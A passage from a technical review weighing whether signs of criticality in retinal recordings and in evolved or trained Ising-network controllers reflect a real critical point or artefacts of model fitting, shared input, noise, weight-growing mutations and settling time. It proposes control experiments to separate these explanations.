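Mastromatteo and Marsili illustrated the effect with 100 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. A stock's state was +1 if anyone traded it within an interval of about half a minute, and −1 otherwise. The specific heat of the fitted model peaked near T = 1, as in the retina. They also simulated events that make later events more likely, and again the fitted models came close to the critical point of a fully connected magnet, though how close depended on the length of the interval. Very short intervals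 show no correlations, and in very long ones almost every unit is active. The useful intervals in between gave the most nearly critical models, so a sensible choice of interval can produce a near-critical fit. Mastromatteo and Marsili call this closeness to a critical point "only apparent".

*On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013) identifies Zipf's law as the most informative distribution at a given entropy. The law could therefore arise simply because researchers choose to record the most informative variables.

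The most recent work on this objection is Carcamo and Lynn's *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (2026). They fitted a model of a magnet, with a single bias h and a single coupling λ, to 146 recordings from mice, most with 1,000 to 12,000 neurons. The strength of the correlations varied almost a hundredfold between recordings, but all the fitted models lay close to h = 0 with λ at or above its critical value of 1. When they shuffled each neuron's activity in time to remove the correlations, the models were no longer critical.

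Their formula for large populations explains the crowding. If m is the average state of the neurons, from −1 to +1, and c is the average covariance between them, then

m₀ = √(m² + c) and h = artanh(m/m₀)/(N m₀).

For fixed m and c, the bias h shrinks as 1/N. At the simulated retina's firing rate, independent neurons would need a bias of −1.74. The magnet fitted to the retina's firing rate and correlation has a bias of −0.03 with 100 neurons and −0.003 with 1,000. The larger model is therefore ten times closer to h = 0, even though its neurons behave the same way.

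This line marks a discontinuous transition, at which a nearly silent state coexists with its mirror image, where nearly all neurons fire. It differs from the continuous critical point of the edge-of-chaos literature. In the example, the magnet reproduces the correlations by making about 97% of the neurons fire at once in 0.2% of the bins, which is unrealistic for a retina. Carcamo and Lynn acknowledge that the magnet misses many features of neural activity. They expect the crowding to occur in more detailed models too, but have shown it only for this one.

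### The retina authors' replies

Tkačik and colleagues had already answered several of these objections in 2014. They first considered independent neurons with very unequal firing rates, which can imitate some signs of criticality. If neurons with the measured rates were independent, two randomly chosen bins would contain the same pattern less than once in a billion comparisons, but in the recording they matched about 4% of the time. This rules out independent neurons with constant rates, but the hidden-variable models do not assume constant rates.

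The researchers showed the film 297 times. To test whether the film alone coordinated the cells, they shuffled the repetitions separately for each cell, which keeps each cell's response to the film but removes any other coordination. All 160 cells were silent in 21.0% of the bins in the real data and in 20.0% after shuffling. The difference is more than ten times the standard error, so the cells are not independent given the film.

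The shuffle shows that the cells are not independent given the film, but this does not settle the dispute. The simulated cells of Nonnenmacher and colleagues are not independent given the film either, because they also share noise, yet they have no connections. The small difference that shuffling makes suggests that the film accounts for much of the coordination. The heat capacity of the shuffled data would be more informative than the probability of silence. If the peak survived shuffling almost unchanged, coordination not due to the film could not be its main cause.

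The researchers also argue that the peak can't come from the stimulus, because it appears with films, checkerboards and flicker alike. The simulation largely undermines this argument, because all three stimuli produced a growing peak there too, with the same order of heights. All three leave the cells with some positive correlation.

Their reply to Schwab and colleagues is stronger. The derivation by Schwab and colleagues requires far fewer hidden variables than neurons, but a checkerboard has many squares that change independently, perhaps as many as there are recorded cells. Aitchison and colleagues later removed this restriction. Any number of hidden variables can produce the peak if together they shift the population's mean energy by an amount proportional to its size. In the checkerboard simulation, a complicated stimulus still produces the peak.

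Tkačik and colleagues also note that interacting units can be mathematically identical to independent units with a shared random input. In a fully connected magnet, the equivalent input must have a variance of exactly 1/N at the critical point, so a shared-input explanation still requires fine-tuning the input's variance. This applies to an input that the units generate themselves, but light from outside the retina can have any variance, and Schwab and colleagues' explanation requires only a broad range. When the two descriptions are equivalent, the same patterns fit both, so a recording of those patterns cannot show which is correct.

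The reply that seems hardest to answer concerns the strength of the correlations. When the researchers made the fitted model's interactions weaker or stronger while keeping the firing rates fixed, the specific heat fell either way. They ask why the measured strength should be special if any sufficiently broad input produces criticality.

This procedure probably changes the fitted model and not the retina. The number and probability of patterns are balanced in the distribution that produced the data, and multiplying the fitted interactions by 0.5 or 2 upsets that balance, much as changing T does. A retina with more correlated cells would have its own fitted model, with a peak near the new measured strength. The simulated stimuli fit this reading, since average correlations from 0.033 to 0.341 all gave peaks near T = 1. Carcamo and Lynn support it directly, because the specific heat of their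 fitted magnets was also highest at the measured interaction strength when they kept the mean activity fixed, although nobody had tuned the magnets.

The retina may still be critical, but given these answers, the growing peak, its position and its fall on either side are not evidence that it must be. An experiment that changes the hidden input could better separate the explanations. Schwab and colleagues suggest varying how widely the input fluctuates, because on their account Zipf's law should disappear when the range becomes narrow. If the retina adapts to restore the critical state, as Tkačik and colleagues propose, the signs of criticality should instead return after a while.

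### Which objections apply to controllers

An artificial controller avoids some of these problems. Its designer can read every unit, so they don't need to pick units at random. To study the effect of size, both Khajehabdollahi and colleagues and Aguilera and Bedia used separate networks of each size. The designer also knows the weights, so a foraging agent's heat capacity is calculated from its own couplings rather than from a model fitted to its activity. The bias toward critical models in fitting therefore does not affect it.

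That bias could affect Aguilera and Bedia's correlation rule, which fits couplings to a list of correlations. The list came from a critical magnet, but many other lists might also have led to nearly critical couplings. The rule uses the same list for every network size, so the average correlation stays about the same as the network grows, as it does in random groups of retinal cells. The formula for the growth of specific heat does not carry over directly, because it gives zero for units that spend half their time in each state, as the rule's targets require. Training controllers on non-critical targets, as suggested earlier, would also show whether a peak near β = 1 requires critical targets.

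Shared input remains a problem for every controller because the sensors act on many units at once. Suppose eight uncoupled units share a sensor input that is weak half of the time (βH = 0.5) and strong the other half (βH = 2). If a researcher pools all the patterns and treats −ln P as the energy, the variance of the energy is 5.9. Calculating the variance separately for each input and averaging the two gives 1.9, so about two thirds of the apparent heat capacity comes from the changing sensor input.

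The ring of neurons suggests that the strength of a sensor's signal matters more than its sign. In a network without biases, reversing the sign of every sensor reverses the preferred state of every other unit but leaves the entropy unchanged. A sensor that only indicates whether food is to the left or right may therefore add little to the pooled variance. One whose signal strengthens as food gets closer could add much more, because it makes many units more predictable at once.

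Aguilera and Bedia's Zipf plots pool patterns from the whole range of sensor readings, so variation in those readings could produce Zipf's law without a tuned critical point. Their evolved controllers drove the same kind of car and did not follow Zipf's law, which suggests that varied readings alone are not sufficient. However, the amount of variation may have differed between the two sets of controllers, because each controller determines how its own car moves. Sensor readings are easy to store with each pattern, unlike the brightness of a scene in an old retinal recording, so a researcher could group the patterns by reading and check whether Zipf's law still holds within each group.

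## Other explanations for the controller results

Shared sensor input can make a controller's activity look critical when it is not. Similarly, a controller may perform or evolve best at a certain β for reasons unrelated to a critical point. The experiments' published settings allow estimates of how large some of these effects could be. Unless a source is named, the figures below are rough calculations from those settings and do not appear in the papers.

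### Criticality or noise

In an Ising controller, β matters only through its product with the weights and biases. A unit under the Glauber rule behaves exactly as if it added random noise to its input and then took the sign of the total. The noise has a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.91/β, so raising β tenfold has the same effect as reducing the noise to a tenth. The distance to criticality, δ, therefore also measures the signal-to-noise ratio. At the foragers' typical δ of −0.41, the noise relative to the weights is 2.6 times weaker than at the heat-capacity peak.

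Khajehabdollahi and colleagues tested the peak on random networks, and the results support this reading. After they scaled the weights to a common overall magnitude, networks of all three sizes peaked at about the same β. In random networks of this design, δ measures little more than how large the weights are compared with the noise.

Less noise is useful whether or not a network has a critical point. Suppose the two motor units that control forward movement each receive an input of 1. The agent accelerates only if both units are at +1, which happens 30% of the time at β = 0.1, 78% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 2.6.

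Noise could also explain why evolution works well near the heat capacity peak. A single unit with input H has an average state of tanh(βH). If a mutation lowers H from 0.5 to 0.3, the average state falls from 0.46 to 0.29 at β = 1, but only from 0.05 to 0.03 at β = 0.1 and from 0.9999 to 0.995 at β = 10. Selection therefore has much larger differences to act on at β = 1. For a given H, a small change in input has the largest effect when βH is 0.77, while the unit's heat capacity peaks when βH is 1.2. Units that never interact would therefore be easiest to tune at a δ of about +0.19, slightly on the disordered side of their peak.

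### Fitted to one value of β

Controllers trained at β = 1 may work there simply because training fitted them to that value. Aguilera and Bedia note that the training value is arbitrary for isolated networks, because the correlation rule rescales the parameters to compensate. Training at β = 2 would have halved the learned weights and moved the heat-capacity peak to β = 2.

Changing β after training can reverse a controller's decisions as well as make them noisier. Suppose a hidden unit has a steady input of 1 and sends its state to a motor unit through a one-way connection of weight 1. The motor unit also has a bias of −0.5. Its average state is +0.30 at β = 1 but −0.05 at β = 0.3, so its preferred direction reverses. This happens because lowering β makes the hidden unit too noisy to outweigh the bias. The reversal doesn't require a phase transition, since two units with a one-way connection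 have none.

If fitting were the whole explanation, performance should usually get worse both above and below β = 1. The car in the valley failed at lower β but still climbed at higher β, which fits the noise explanation better. The double pendulum's behaviour became less varied both above and below β = 1, which is compatible with fitting, noise or criticality.

Weight size causes a similar problem in other trained networks. Jalan and colleagues link the LSTMs' crossing into chaos to the absence of a penalty on large weights. They also describe image-recognition networks that perform well near the edge of chaos, and they report that the phase diagram can guide the choice of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. The distance between such a network and the edge of chaos may therefore depend partly on the strength of the penalty its designer chose.

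### Mutations that enlarge the weights

In the forager experiments, the initial weights lie between −1 and 1, but a mutation replaces a weight with a random value between −2 and 2. If mutation eventually replaced every weight, their typical size would double and δ would fall by 0.30 even without selection. Mutation could therefore account for much of the shift in δ from the peak to about −0.41, or to −0.55 in the earlier study by Prosi and colleagues.

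The experiments probably ran long enough for this to happen. In each generation, 15 of the 50 agents are duplicates with a 10% chance of mutation, and some of these duplicates become parents of the mated offspring. If survival were random, a line of descent would acquire a mutation about every 23 generations, or about 170 in 4,000 generations. A twelve-unit controller has between 44 and 72 weights that can affect its behaviour, depending on whether the two directions of a connection have separate weights. After 170 mutations, each replacing a random weight, 2% to 9% of the original weights would remain.

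The estimate of −0.30 is still uncertain, because other parts of the algorithm also change the size of the weights. Mating averages the parents' weights, and an equal blend of two unrelated parents reduces the typical weight size by a factor of 1.4, which raises δ by 0.15. This effect is smaller once the population is closely related. Mutation adds and removes connections, and doubling the number of connections would lower δ by about 0.15.

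The evolution strategy has a different bias in the same direction. It repeatedly adds small steps to the weights, and even steps in random directions make weights larger on average. Random steps of only 0.016 per weight per generation would double the weights' typical size in 4,000 generations. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues kept the learning rate and search width constant so that shrinking steps would not look like convergence, but this also lets the random growth continue. This growth could explain why their populations became more ordered even without selection pressure.

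The researchers had suspected that the genetic algorithm kept populations from becoming less ordered, but they dismissed this idea when the evolution strategy gave the same result. Both algorithms tend to enlarge the weights, however, so the matching results don't rule out a shared bias.

### Evidence that selection also matters

Populations on the hard task end closer to the peak than those on the easy task, but the mutation range cannot directly explain this difference because the same operator acts in both tasks. It could have an indirect effect if successful lineages accumulate fewer mutations on the hard task. Comparing the number of mutations and the typical weight size between the tasks would test this.

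Populations that started far on the disordered side provide stronger evidence of selection. Moving from a δ of +1 to −0.41 is a change of 1.41. Replacing every weight at random would account for only 0.30 of this, and even selection that pushed every weight to its limit of −2 or 2 would account for only 0.54. So β must have risen at least sevenfold, unless the networks also gained many connections.

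The ordered populations that never learned the hard task provide a test of drift. Their motionless agents all had a fitness of 2, so many mutations would not have affected survival. If mutation steadily enlarged the weights, these populations should have become even more ordered, but with the genetic algorithm they stayed close to their starting δ. This is evidence against drift, but it is not decisive, because if the program breaks ties by position in a list, it could keep copying the same agents and few mutations would accumulate.

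### How far β can drift

Each mutation in the genetic algorithm also multiplies β by a random factor. The papers give its distribution as N(1, 0.02) without specifying whether 0.02 is the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.14, seven times as large.

| | 0.02 is the standard deviation | 0.02 is the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in β per mutation | 2% | 14% |
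| Mutations before random drift typically reaches a factor of 10 | About 13,000 | About 270 |
| Change in δ after 170 unselected mutations | About 0 ± 0.11 | About +0.8 ± 0.8 |

β tends to fall with the larger steps because equal percentage increases and decreases do not cancel. For example, a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves β about 2% lower.

The second number is more likely a standard deviation than a variance. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues use the same notation for the evolution strategy, and although they call the second number a variance in one sentence and a standard deviation in another, their formula uses it as a standard deviation. The public code for the earlier study, *evolution dynamical regime*, is in Python, whose usual functions for normal random numbers also take a standard deviation. The code's description does not give the value, so confirming this would require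 checking the program itself.

On this reading, a population that starts at β = 10 has almost no chance of drifting back to β = 1. Drifting that far would take 13,000 mutations, or about 300,000 generations at one mutation every 23 generations. Selection could get there in about 145 steps, but only if every small reduction in β improved fitness. In a strongly ordered network, a 2% reduction hardly changes behaviour, so it has little effect on fitness. These populations may therefore have failed to become less ordered as much because of the step size as because of the ruggedness of the landscape. Testing larger mutations of β would distinguish these explanations.

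Explaining the disordered populations requires selection whether the mutation steps are 2% or 14%. With 2% steps, drift alone would take about 10,000 mutations to raise β sevenfold. With 14% steps, β tends to fall, and any one population has only about a 2% chance of a sevenfold rise in 170 mutations. Selection must therefore have favoured less noise in populations that started far on the disordered side. This does not show that selection favoured the critical point, especially since the populations continued past it.

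### Too little time to settle

A controller can also perform badly because it has not finished responding to its sensors. The foragers' networks make ten passes between sensor readings, and large networks settle slowly near a critical point. In a large network with equal couplings, 0.003% of a small disturbance remains after ten passes at half the critical coupling strength, but 17% remains at 90% of the critical strength and 42% at 95%. Selection might therefore move a network away from the critical point simply because ten passes are too few for it to settle there.

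This explanation is less convincing for the twelve-unit controllers. At the critical point of an equally coupled network, settling time grows roughly as the square root of the number of units, which suggests only a few passes for the eight units that are free to change.

Settling could be a bigger problem deep in the ordered regime, where units get stuck. If a unit has to flip against an input of 1 before the network can reach a better pattern, the chance that it flips at least once in ten passes is 72% at β = 1, 5% at β = 2.6 and about two in a hundred million at β = 10. The motionless agents in ordered populations could be stuck in this way.

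Ten passes may be slightly too few, because the agents in Khajehabdollahi and colleagues' test were fittest with 20. But they did worse with 40, which shouldn't happen if incomplete settling were the only problem. A fully settled network keeps no trace of earlier sensor readings, so some leftover activity may act as useful memory. However, the test had only five populations per setting, too few to rule out chance.

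The paper compares fitness but does not report how δ changed with the number of passes, and it leaves the effect of that number on the best regime to future work. If slow settling keeps the foragers away from the peak, populations given more passes should end closer to it.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

In trained controllers, the heat-capacity peak grows with size, while the controllers that Aguilera and Bedia evolved for the task have no clear peak. These two existing controls help to show that training produces the peak, but they do not show that the peak improves performance.

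The random controllers that Aguilera and Bedia used as a baseline for the correlation rule had a much wider range of weights than their example of a trained controller, so the two groups can differ in signal-to-noise ratio as well as in what they have learned. Shuffling a trained controller's weights among its connections would keep the weights' sizes and signs the same. If shuffled controllers climbed the hill as often as trained ones, the learned arrangement would not matter. Shuffling can move the heat-capacity peak, so a researcher would have to measure δ again.

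Shuffling an evolved forager's weights would destroy its strategy, so the shuffled network's failure to forage would prove little. Shuffled networks would be more useful as starting points for new evolution. If they evolved as quickly as unshuffled random networks with the same β and weight size but a different δ, noise would be the better explanation.

**Evolution without selection.** To measure drift, a researcher could assign fitness scores to agents at random and leave everything else unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues ran this kind of control for cellular automata, but neither forager paper reports one. It should not take long, since a set of simulations takes an estimated 12 to 48 hours, according to the description of the forager code. Another set of runs could restrict new weights to between −1 and 1. If populations under selection still settled near −0.41, the wider mutation range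 could not be the cause.

Aguilera and Bedia gave each neuron its own inverse temperature, β, as a mathematical step in deriving the heat-capacity rule. A simulation could change β for the hidden units while keeping it fixed for the motor units. If performance then hardly changed, the original effect of β probably came from noise in the motor units. The test would not fully separate the two sources of noise, because noise in the hidden units still reaches the motor units through their connections.

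**Different wiring with the same noise.** Rewiring a network can move it across its critical point without changing β or the size of any weight. The table gives the critical β for large networks in which every unit has four connections of strength 1.

| Connections | Critical β |
|---|---|
| Random partners, all positive | 0.35 |
| Square grid, all positive | 0.44 |
| Random partners, positive or negative at random | 0.66 |

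At β = 0.4, the network with random partners and positive connections is ordered and the grid is disordered, even though each unit has the same amount of noise and the same number of equally strong connections in both. A similar experiment with controllers could change the wiring or signs among the hidden units, retrain the connections to the sensors and motors, and compare performance. If performance varied with δ while the noise stayed the same, that would be much better evidence for criticality than a test that changes only β.

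The 32-neuron neuromorphic chip comes closest to this control because its firing rates stayed steady, but the strength of its recurrent connections and the length of its memory still changed.

**Fixed distance during evolution.** After the 2018 pilot experiment, Khajehabdollahi proposed two overlapping layers of connections, one for evolution and one for learning. A similar design could use one layer to hold δ at a chosen value while selection improves the other. To control for noise, the program would have to adjust δ by changing the wiring or signs, while keeping β and the overall weight size fixed.

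**Peak growth in evolved controllers.** An evolved controller has no larger version of itself, but researchers could evolve many populations at each of several network sizes and compare their average peaks. They would have to adjust the initial weights for size, because a hidden unit can receive up to 11 inputs in the twelve-unit network and 27 in the 28-unit network. With the same β and range of weights, the larger network would start about 0.2 lower in δ. If the published runs did not include this adjustment, the populations of larger networks that started at β = 10 were even more ordered than those of smaller ones, which may partly explain why they evolved so poorly.
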